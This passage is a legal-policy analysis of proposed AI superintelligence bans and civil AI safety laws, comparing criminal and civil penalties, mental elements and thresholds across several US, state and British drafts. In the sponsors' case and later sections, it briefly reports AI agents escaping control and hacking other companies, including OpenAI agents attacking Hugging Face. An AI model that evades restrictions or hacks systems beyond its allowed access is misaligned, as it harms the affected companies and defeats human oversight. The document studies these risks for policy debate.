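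The bill also bans systems that show at least one "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill names six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

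This may be the bill's most important prohibition, because it could apply to systems that already exist. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

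A press release does not have the force of law, and a court could decide that a model that writes code under human direction helps with research without automating it. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a doubling qualifies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is probably right for weaker chatbots, but developers of the leading models could not rely on it.

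The bill's scope depends as much on the acts it bans as on the traits of the systems it covers. A ban on possession could apply to a university that keeps a downloaded model for study, and a ban on funding could apply to a laboratory's investors. The British draft punishes work designed to improve a precursor skill, but has no general offence of possessing a system with that skill.

### The pause and the charter

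Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times the draft treaties' limit on new training. A model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the threshold but would still be illegal if it had one of the six traits.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who nominates the head of a cabinet department and oversees its hiring. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it took over staff from 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates, which could take much longer.

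A president who opposed the bill could also defeat its purpose by quickly filling the department with like-minded officials and publishing weak rules. Donald Trump would have a reason to do so. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors could guard against this by writing minimum safety rules into the bill, so that the pause could not end without them.

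After the pause, a company could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would also need approval for each model before deployment. The charter applies to the company itself, whereas the permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill apply to particular systems, chips and model weights. Withdrawing a charter could therefore stop all of a company's advanced AI work at once. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Superintelligence would remain illegal even for a company with a charter.

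### Who could go to prison

According to Tom's Guide, "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violate the law. The first group would presumably include a chief executive who approved an illegal training run, and the second would include someone working alone.

Junior employees fall into neither group. In this respect the bill is much narrower than the British draft, which can cover even contractors. But section 2 of the federal criminal code treats anyone who intentionally helps with a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves. A prosecutor could use it against an engineer who knew the project was illegal.

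The engineer could reply that Congress deliberately left employees out. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument. Congress had made it a crime to transport a woman across state lines for immoral purposes, and the Court refused to let prosecutors convict a woman of conspiracy merely for agreeing to travel. If the sponsors want to spare junior staff, they should say so in the bill instead of leaving it to the courts.

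Recklessness usually requires awareness in American criminal law. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that criminal law generally calls a person reckless only for disregarding a risk they know about. Unless the bill defined the word differently, the prosecution would have to prove something like this:

1. The company built or deployed a system that the law forbids.
2. The defendant had a decision-making role in it.
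3. The defendant knew of a serious risk that the system was forbidden.
4. The defendant went ahead without a good reason.

A director who read test results showing that a model could break into computers, and released the model anyway hoping nobody would notice, would probably be guilty. If she never saw the results, she would probably be innocent, although a court might convict her under the British draft for failing to think about the danger.

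This could give directors a reason not to ask for tests. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, but it is hard to prove that a director avoided a report on purpose. Requiring tests and sending the results to named managers would be a better remedy.

Twenty years is the maximum, so a judge could impose much less. If the bill gave no figure for the fines, the general federal limit for a felony would apply, which is $250,000 for an individual or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is higher. An executive whose shares rose by hundreds of millions of dollars because of an illegal model could therefore be fined far more than $250,000.

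### Attempts and circumvention

The sponsors say that the penalties would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. They need to mention attempts because no general federal law makes it illegal to attempt a crime. Without that wording, a company that planned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations could argue that it had not completed an offence if inspectors stopped the run at 10^24.

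To win a conviction on this charge, prosecutors would have to show that the managers meant to go past the limit, perhaps using the training plan or the order for chips as evidence. Recklessness would not be enough, because an attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime, as the Supreme Court noted in *Braxton v. United States* (1991), a case about attempted murder.

Circumvention is harder to identify, and the sponsors' releases do not define it. A developer who trains two models at 6 × 10^24 operations each and then merges them appears to be evading the threshold. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 because the pause begins at 10^25 appears to be complying, although both chose their numbers with the law in mind.

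Banking law has dealt with the same difficulty. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had done this, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew it was illegal. Congress soon removed the need for that proof. The law had already described the prohibited conduct, however, and a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison should do the same, for example by adding together the compute of models that a developer later combines.

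### What the "corporate death penalty" would do

In their releases, the sponsors threaten companies with "the corporate death penalty", a slogan with no fixed meaning in federal law. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which relies on the early summary, explains it as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide reports less drastic penalties. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could take intellectual property and other assets associated with the violation.

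The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill is a federal permission to work on advanced AI, and losing it would not dissolve a company. American companies generally get their legal existence from a state, most often Delaware, whose attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's state charter for abusing its powers. If Google lost its federal charter, it could still run its search engine and sell advertising. A company that sells only advanced AI would still exist, but it would have almost nothing left to sell.

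Federal banking law has a close precedent. Since 1992, a national bank convicted of money laundering has risked losing its federal charter, a provision that bankers also call the death penalty. Regulators are reluctant to revoke a charter because doing so hurts customers and employees as well as managers. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, its regulator capped the size of its American retail business but left its charter in place.

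A penalty that destroys a company is also hard to undo. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies and collapsed. Three years later, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had misdescribed to the jury the state of mind required for guilt, but by then the firm had no business left to revive. A court could reduce this risk under the AI bill by suspending a company's charter during an appeal and revoking it only afterwards.

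Forfeiture might hurt a large company more than the loss of its charter. The assets associated with an illegal training run could include the model weights and perhaps a data centre worth billions of dollars. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids excessive fines, sets some limit on forfeiture. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller whose only crime was failing to declare it at the airport. A company could argue that losing its data centre was disproportionate if it had only missed a deadline for renewing its charter, but hardly if it had knowingly built a superintelligence.

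Forfeiture normally makes the government the owner of what it seizes, which would be strange for a system that nobody is supposed to have. The bill partly addresses this by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The comparison is only partly accurate. Landes advises readers to attribute it to press coverage, but it comes from the sponsors themselves.

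| Conduct | Law | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Atomic Energy Act, sections 92 and 222(b) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Taking part in or supporting the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | None stated | Any term of years, or life |
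| Running a nuclear reactor without a licence | Atomic Energy Act, sections 101 and 222(a) | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Violating the AI bill's prohibitions | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The bill's maximum sentence of 20 years matches the figure in section 832(a), which covers helping a hostile weapons programme. Unlawfully developing an atomic weapon in the United States carries a minimum of 25 years, five more than the AI bill's maximum. If the sponsors believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, 20 years is a surprisingly lenient maximum for building it deliberately.

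For lesser violations, the bill is harsher than nuclear law. Deploying an advanced AI model without approval resembles running a reactor without a licence, which normally carries up to 10 years in prison and only if the violation is wilful. Under the AI bill, a manager who was only reckless could apparently face 20 years. To follow nuclear law more closely, the bill would reserve the longest sentences for people who knowingly build superintelligence and set a much lower maximum for breaches of the pause or the charter rules.

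Anyone who develops an atomic weapon knows they are doing so, but an AI developer may not know that a model has a forbidden trait until after training. This makes the recklessness requirement an important protection and is another reason to separate the penalties.

### The sponsors' case

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar argue mainly from recent failures to control AI systems. In a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". They also say that people have used AI to create new viruses, and warn that the same ability could produce biological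 weapons.

The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quotes comparable promises from Meta and OpenAI in 2025. Its release says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. This is a good argument for a law, because a company that keeps a voluntary promise may lose business to one that does not. But it supports a narrower law than the sponsors wrote. The companies promised to stop when their safeguards fell short, while the bill would stop every large project, including any with adequate safeguards.

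The escapes justify strict rules on testing and security more directly than they justify a permanent ban. To justify a ban, one must also believe that no company will learn to control a much more capable system, or that a mistake would be too harmful to let any company try. Sanders takes the second view. According to Common Dreams, he told reporters he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a father or grandfather asleep at the wheel.

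Neither release explains why individuals should go to prison instead of paying fines, apart from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Reason objects more broadly that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, regardless of what harm it had done. The law already does this for some dangerous objects, including nuclear weapons, but it usually describes them more precisely.

### A narrower bill in the next Congress

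When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress in November. After the party won, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban, the bill's three main elements. The bill remained in committee.

In a later podcast interview, released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. He thought it might attract some Republicans. It would need their votes, because current Senate rules require 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

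When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. But Reason found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The obvious substitute for a definition is the bill's first precursor trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Casar copied those words, the shorter bill would omit the new department and the charters but keep the prohibition most likely to affect models already in use. ControlAI's British draft has narrower wording he could use, which exempts research that people approve stage by stage.

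## The case for fines without new crimes

Many people who want binding rules for frontier AI would enforce them with fines, without creating new crimes. The rules would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report accidents or submit to testing. Others oppose a ban on advanced AI, whatever the penalty. Legislators have been more receptive to fines than to prison, and New York and California have both enacted laws that rely on civil penalties.

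### What the civil texts require

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

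Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contact details. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is much milder than the version legislators first passed in 2025, which allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

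The attorney general can seek these penalties only from developers above the revenue threshold, so a well-funded laboratory with no product would escape them even if it hid an incident or lied about catastrophic risks.

Sanders and Casar complain that AI companies break their voluntary promises. New York's duty to follow a published framework partly addresses this, because a company that breaks a promise in its framework could be fined. But each company decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company with a demanding framework therefore risks more fines than a careless company with a vague one.

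California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of New York's amended text. Both set the same thresholds for compute and revenue, and both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

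The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is much stricter. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter, developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights, and could not deploy a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas New York and California cap theirs. The department would also have to plan for extreme cases, with options including nationalising AI systems.

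Legisletter's summary does not specify who would sue. Federal law lets the government recover a civil fine through a civil suit when a statute specifies no other method, so the Justice Department could presumably bring the case.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a lighter federal alternative proposed by Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025. It would require a safety framework from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years. The framework would have to state when the developer would stop training or deploying a model. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users would also have to publish the rules that govern their models' behaviour if children might use their products.

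A breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would enforce the law. Ball does not specify an amount for fines but refers to the civil penalties in the FTC's governing statute. That statute normally allows them only when a company breaks an existing rule or order, so a developer could argue that its first failure to publish a framework should lead to an order to publish one, not a fine. The draft should say whether a first breach carries a penalty.

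### A federal draft with crimes for fraudsters

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes civil penalties for developers and criminal penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. It is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

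Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in New York, and hire licensed independent auditors twice a year. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the developers' reports could sue. Either could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply.

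The criminal provisions, in sections 131 and 132, apply when someone commits an existing crime "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The maximum prison term would be 20 years for mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, 30 years for bank fraud, and three years for impersonating a federal official. Federal law already sets these maximums, so the draft would mainly raise fines. A developer would not commit any of these offences merely because a fraudster misused its model.

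Auditors face little punishment under Obernolte and Trahan's draft. It forbids them to knowingly misrepresent a material fact in a report, but sets no fine for doing so and protects them from most lawsuits. A dishonest auditor could lose its licence. Because auditors would send their reports to a federal agency, prosecutors could also use section 1001, the existing law against lying to the government.

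The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. This would probably displace large parts of the New York and California laws for three years. The developers' federal duties would then lapse too, unless Congress renewed them.

| Text | Status | Main duty | Amount | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | State attorney general |
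| SB 53 | California law; in force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| S. 2938 | US Senate bill; sent to committee in September 2025 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day | Nobody named in the summary |
| Ball's draft | Private draft | Publish a safety framework and rules for model behaviour | No figure | FTC |
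| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire auditors | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill with a narrow criminal clause. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to certify certain facts about their models under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California.

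The content of the certificate changed as the bill progressed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes a version in which developers would have had to state under oath, before training a model, whether it could reasonably have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, said this was impossible to know. He had a point, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

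By August, the certificate had to describe the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that the developer's precautions would fail to prevent them. This was more practical, but a company officer still had to swear to a judgment about the future.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He said perjury requires an intentional lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count.

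The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, conceded that Wiener was generally correct about intent, but argued that the certificate was too imprecise to swear to safely. Officers would have to decide which risks to mention, and might face prosecution for leaving out a disastrous but unlikely one. Lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful to the government. The firm also expected the legal costs to hurt start-ups more than large companies.

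Wiener was right that an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not be committing perjury. She would commit perjury if she swore that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon after reading a test report that showed it could. But the critics' worry had some basis in California law, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true the same as a statement they know to be false. An honest belief is still a defence, and an officer could protect herself by stating her uncertainty. Wiener could have reduced the problem by asking officers to swear only to facts, such as which tests they ran and the results.

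In August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 1047 to remove the perjury penalty and change the legal standard for developers (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, describes the changes. Developers would send unsworn statements of compliance to the attorney general, and would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. The amendments also removed the bill's proposed regulator and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

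The amended bill created no new criminal liability, but Calvin notes that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still apply. California already makes it a felony to knowingly file a false instrument in a public office, although a court would have to decide whether a compliance statement counts as an instrument. Removing the clause may therefore have changed the law less than either side suggested.

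The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 despite the concession, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which had no perjury clause and required less of developers.

It is hard to tell how much the perjury clause hurt SB 1047. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024), when it still contained the clause, and Newsom vetoed a version without it. But the clause gave opponents a simple and frightening claim that Wiener had to rebut. If a crime that applied only to liars was this controversial, a bill that includes prison terms of 20 years or life for developers will probably face much stronger opposition.

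### Why opponents reject new crimes

One reason to avoid new crimes is that the science is uncertain. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that his bill focused on hypothetical risks at the expense of demonstrable ones. Andreessen Horowitz said the industry had no standard way to measure whether a model was safe. Ball argues that the technology is at too early a stage for detailed rules. He would rely mainly on the common law of negligence, under which courts decide case by case whether a company took reasonable care.

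The argument from uncertainty was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 made one of the hypothetical risks real. It is still a reason to oppose long sentences for building superintelligence. It is a weaker reason to oppose reporting duties, because incident reports and test results are how governments would learn which dangers are real. Negligence law is also seriously limited here, since a victim normally has to suffer harm before suing.

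Opponents also fear losing useful research. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". He said more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Lofgren worried about openly published models, which small companies use because they cannot afford to build their own. She expected developers to stop releasing these models if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse.

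Castro's objection applies to any ban, including one enforced by fines. It would be more persuasive if he had shown that these benefits require the systems the bill forbids, since less capable models may deliver many of them. The threat of prison may also deter lawful work. A company can weigh a possible fine against a project's value and spread the cost among its shareholders, but an engineer would serve a prison sentence alone. If the law does not clearly define the offence, she may refuse valuable, lawful work that comes close to it.

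Developers might also move. Y Combinator predicted that SB 1047 would drive innovation out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill's text contained no such link to California and that courts presume state laws do not apply outside the state. New York's law avoids this dispute by expressly covering models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold some AI products from the European Union as evidence that companies would leave. But those decisions show that companies will keep products out of a strictly regulated market, not that they will move their laboratories.

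At the national level, ITIF argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office responds that his bill with Casar would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not wait for China to agree. Fines would not solve this problem either, because a developer that had to stop work would fall behind foreign rivals whatever the penalty.

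Finally, opponents say that existing criminal law is adequate. Andreessen Horowitz cites federal crimes that cover weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and says that the law should punish bad conduct rather than regulate the technology. This approach is better suited to a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen than to a developer whose model causes harm that nobody intended. The main federal hacking statute generally applies only to someone who intentionally broke into a computer or knowingly sent the code that damaged it, so it would probably not apply if nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors can bring manslaughter charges for recklessly causing a death, but only after someone has died. Existing law therefore leaves a gap for developers who take extreme risks but have not yet hurt anyone.

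### Whether fines come too late

Supporters of a ban can reply that a fine paid after an irreversible disaster protects nobody, and that a company will treat a predictable fine as a cost of doing business.

The point about cost is strong against the state laws. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Even the minimum under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, about $365 million for a full year of violations, would be less than 2% of that company's annual revenue. A developer that expected to earn billions by releasing a model first might pay the fine rather than comply.

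Legislatures can make fines larger without creating a crime. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, and a legislature could choose a higher percentage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose far more than $1 million a day.

The argument that fines come too late is much weaker, because a prison sentence also comes after the crime. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to prosecute its developers. Criminal law can prevent a disaster only by deterring people or by punishing the steps that lead to it, and fines can do both. Before any disaster happens, for example, New York can fine a company for hiding a dangerous incident.

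Civil enforcement can also stop a project directly, through an injunction. A company cannot budget for an injunction as it can for a fine, because a judge can jail managers who disobey it for contempt of court. Managers would then go to prison for defying a specific order, which avoids much of the uncertainty about what the law forbids.

However, an injunction can only enforce duties the law contains. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, a judge could order a developer to publish its framework or admit its auditors, but the draft does not prohibit building a dangerous model. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as Legisletter describes it, lets developers deploy a model only if they take part in the tests, but apparently does not require the model to pass them.

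## Whether the forbidden conduct can be defined

People need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, because a director who misreads an unclear one may go to prison, whereas a company that misreads an unclear civil rule can pay its fine and change its practice. The drafts restrict AI development mainly by forbidding four kinds of conduct: exceeding a compute threshold, acting without a licence, creating a system with certain capabilities, and working towards such a system.

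### What the prosecution must prove

Chip purchases, electricity bills and training logs are good evidence of whether a company exceeded a compute threshold. It is harder to decide which operations count. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^24 to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to have an older model write the training data. The total is above the threshold, but the training run alone is not. A statute that makes exceeding the threshold punishable by prison should define which operations count.

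Acting without a permit is easy to prove once it is clear that the company needed one. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, whether it needed one can depend on whether a system's capabilities are at or very near the frontier. A developer's duties therefore depend partly on how good its rivals' models are, and rivals may keep their best models secret. But a developer in doubt can apply for a permit and get an official answer before it starts training, which is usually not possible under an outright ban.

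If the offence is creating a system with forbidden capabilities, the prosecution has to prove what the system can do, and the proposals set different thresholds. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", while the Sanders–Casar bill requires a system to surpass humans in only most domains. A model that outperformed people at nine tasks in ten would probably meet the bill's definition but not the one in Scher and colleagues' proposal. The difference matters less for that proposal because its main prohibitions depend on compute and the type of research.

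ControlAI's British draft instead defines superintelligence by whether a system could overcome the authorities. It lists four authorities, joined by "and", but doesn't make clear whether the system must be able to overcome all four or only one. If one is enough, a model that could help a gang sabotage the electricity grid and evade the police might already count as superintelligence.

An offence of working towards a forbidden system allows the earliest prosecution, but prosecutors must prove that the work was heading towards such a system. The wording of the British draft makes this harder. Section 6 defines an accelerant as an objective, but section 14 punishes "activities falling within the description" of one. A company that builds AI agents to run its research is clearly pursuing the objective of automated research, but a university that rents the same agents and lets them plan an experiment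 could argue that it was only using them.

| Draft | Main kinds of conduct | What a violator does | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Compute; capability | Develops, possesses or uses a system above 10^24 operations, or builds human-level AI or superintelligence | Left to national law |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Compute; working towards | Trains a new model above 10^24, or does Restricted Research | Left to national law |
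| Scher and colleagues | Compute; licence; working towards | Trains above 10^24, trains between 10^22 and 10^24 without approval, or does Restricted Research | Left to national law |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Licence | Defies a refusal, breaks a permit's conditions, or uses or improves a frontier model without a permit | Open defiance; knowledge; none mentioned for the last |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Licence | Deploys a covered system without a permit | None announced |
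| ControlAI | Capability; working towards | Develops, facilitates or deploys superintelligence, or pursues an accelerant | Intention; reckless disregard is enough for development |
| Sanders and Casar | All four | Builds superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait, or breaks the pause or charter rules | Recklessness |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Compute; licence | Deploys a model above 10^26 without taking part in federal tests | None mentioned; fines only |

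### One training run under each draft

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, at a steady pace and without asking permission. It lets AI agents decide which research directions to pursue. After training, the company finds that the model is much better at breaking into computers than its previous one, and keeps the new model for internal use. Assume that each text is in force where the company operates.

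| Total operations | When the run reaches this level | Rules that apply from this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | After about 29 minutes | Reporting under the book's treaty; written approval under the MIRI agreement |
| 10^24 | After 2 days | Bans under all three treaties; registration under the 2024 model bill |
| 10^25 | After 20 days | Pause under the Sanders–Casar bill |
| 10^26 | Never | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; New York and California laws |

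The three treaties forbid the run, but it is a crime only if national law makes it one. A legislature that did so would have to decide whether the offence began on the second day, when the run passed the 10^24 limit, or on the first, when the company started a run it intended to take past that limit. The first day is the better choice, since inspectors could then act before the company had a forbidden model.

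The agents' work probably breaks the research rules of both 2025 treaties if it produces better ways of training frontier models. Each state would have to penalise the researchers and organisations responsible, but neither treaty defines who the researcher is when software chose the experiment. Responsibility would sensibly fall on the company and the managers who let the agents choose. The model's hacking skill doesn't affect the breach of the compute limit, though it might make governments respond more urgently.

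The answer is less certain under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. The company should have registered before it started, but the bill does not clearly make failing to register a crime. If the model was close to the frontier, or reached 80% on one of the official benchmarks, the company also needed a training permit. Anyone who kept improving the model after that point committed the lesser offence of working on a frontier model without a permit. The company might not be able to say which day the offence began, because that would depend on monthly tests it may never have run. If the agency had refused a permit before the run, going ahead would be a felony from the start.

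Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, the company has probably done nothing criminal. The bill requires a permit to deploy a model, and the company has not released this one, though a court would have to decide whether internal use counts as deployment. The company may not be a covered developer either. At half their maximum speed, H100 chips would need about 28 million chip-hours for the run, which would cost $56 million to $84 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. That is far below the bill's $1 billion threshold, which the company would reach only if it also spent heavily on other models. The Center also proposes monitoring hardware, so officials might learn about the run even if the company didn't need a permit.

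In Britain, the number of operations would not matter, because ControlAI's draft has no ceiling on training. The company's decision to let agents choose research directions would probably be a crime once the agents did a substantial part of the work without human approval before each important stage. A director's approval of the overall goal of making the model better at programming would not be enough if the agents also chose the methods without human approval.

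The hacking skill could lead to a second charge. The company did not design its work to produce that skill, so the prosecution would have to rely on recklessness. The offence would have taken place during training, but the fact that allows the court to presume a substantial risk was discovered only afterwards. The prosecution would still have to show that the company responded to the risk unreasonably. The company could be guilty, and so could any employee who was partly responsible and had no defence.

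The draft does not clearly define how much better the model has to be. Section 13 treats an improvement as "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. But that definition applies only "for the purposes of this section", and the much more serious offence in section 7 uses the same word without defining it. A court would probably adopt the same meaning, but it would still have to choose a baseline. A new model starts training with no skills, so almost every model improves at hacking compared with its starting point. The company's previous model is a fairer baseline, but a new company would not have one.

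The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest of the criminal texts on this question. By the twentieth day at the latest, the run breaks the pause or, if the pause has ended, the charter rules. The offenders are the decision-makers who approved the run, at least if they knew of a serious risk that it would pass 10^25. Their knowledge would be easy to prove because the number was in their training plan. They might be guilty of an attempt on the first day.

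Under the bill's rules on precursor traits, the company may have been breaking the law by possessing the agents before it trained anything, because they are good evidence of a system that can automate AI research. If it rented them from another developer, that developer's managers could also face charges. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Agents that only plan experiments for a different model do not clearly have this ability.

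The managers may not have been reckless about the hacking skill if they had no reason to expect it. But the bill also bans possessing a system with a forbidden trait, and if they keep the model after reading the test results, they do so knowingly. According to the release in Orlando Advocate, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. This suggests a company could keep a model while making it safe. The bill should state this expressly and give companies a short period to report what they have found. Otherwise, managers who discover a forbidden trait may think it safer to delete the evidence than to call the department.

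The company has broken no rule under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the run used only half of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, an online bill tracker, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes a risk that adversaries could weaponise a system, which might describe the new model well. However, the duty to take part in tests applies only to systems above the threshold. The company would also fall below the thresholds in New York and California.

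A company could therefore lawfully continue under one text while its managers faced prosecution under another. The compute limits are the clearest tests and can be applied earliest, but none of them depends on the model's skill at hacking, which would worry a security service most.

### Bans defined by outcome

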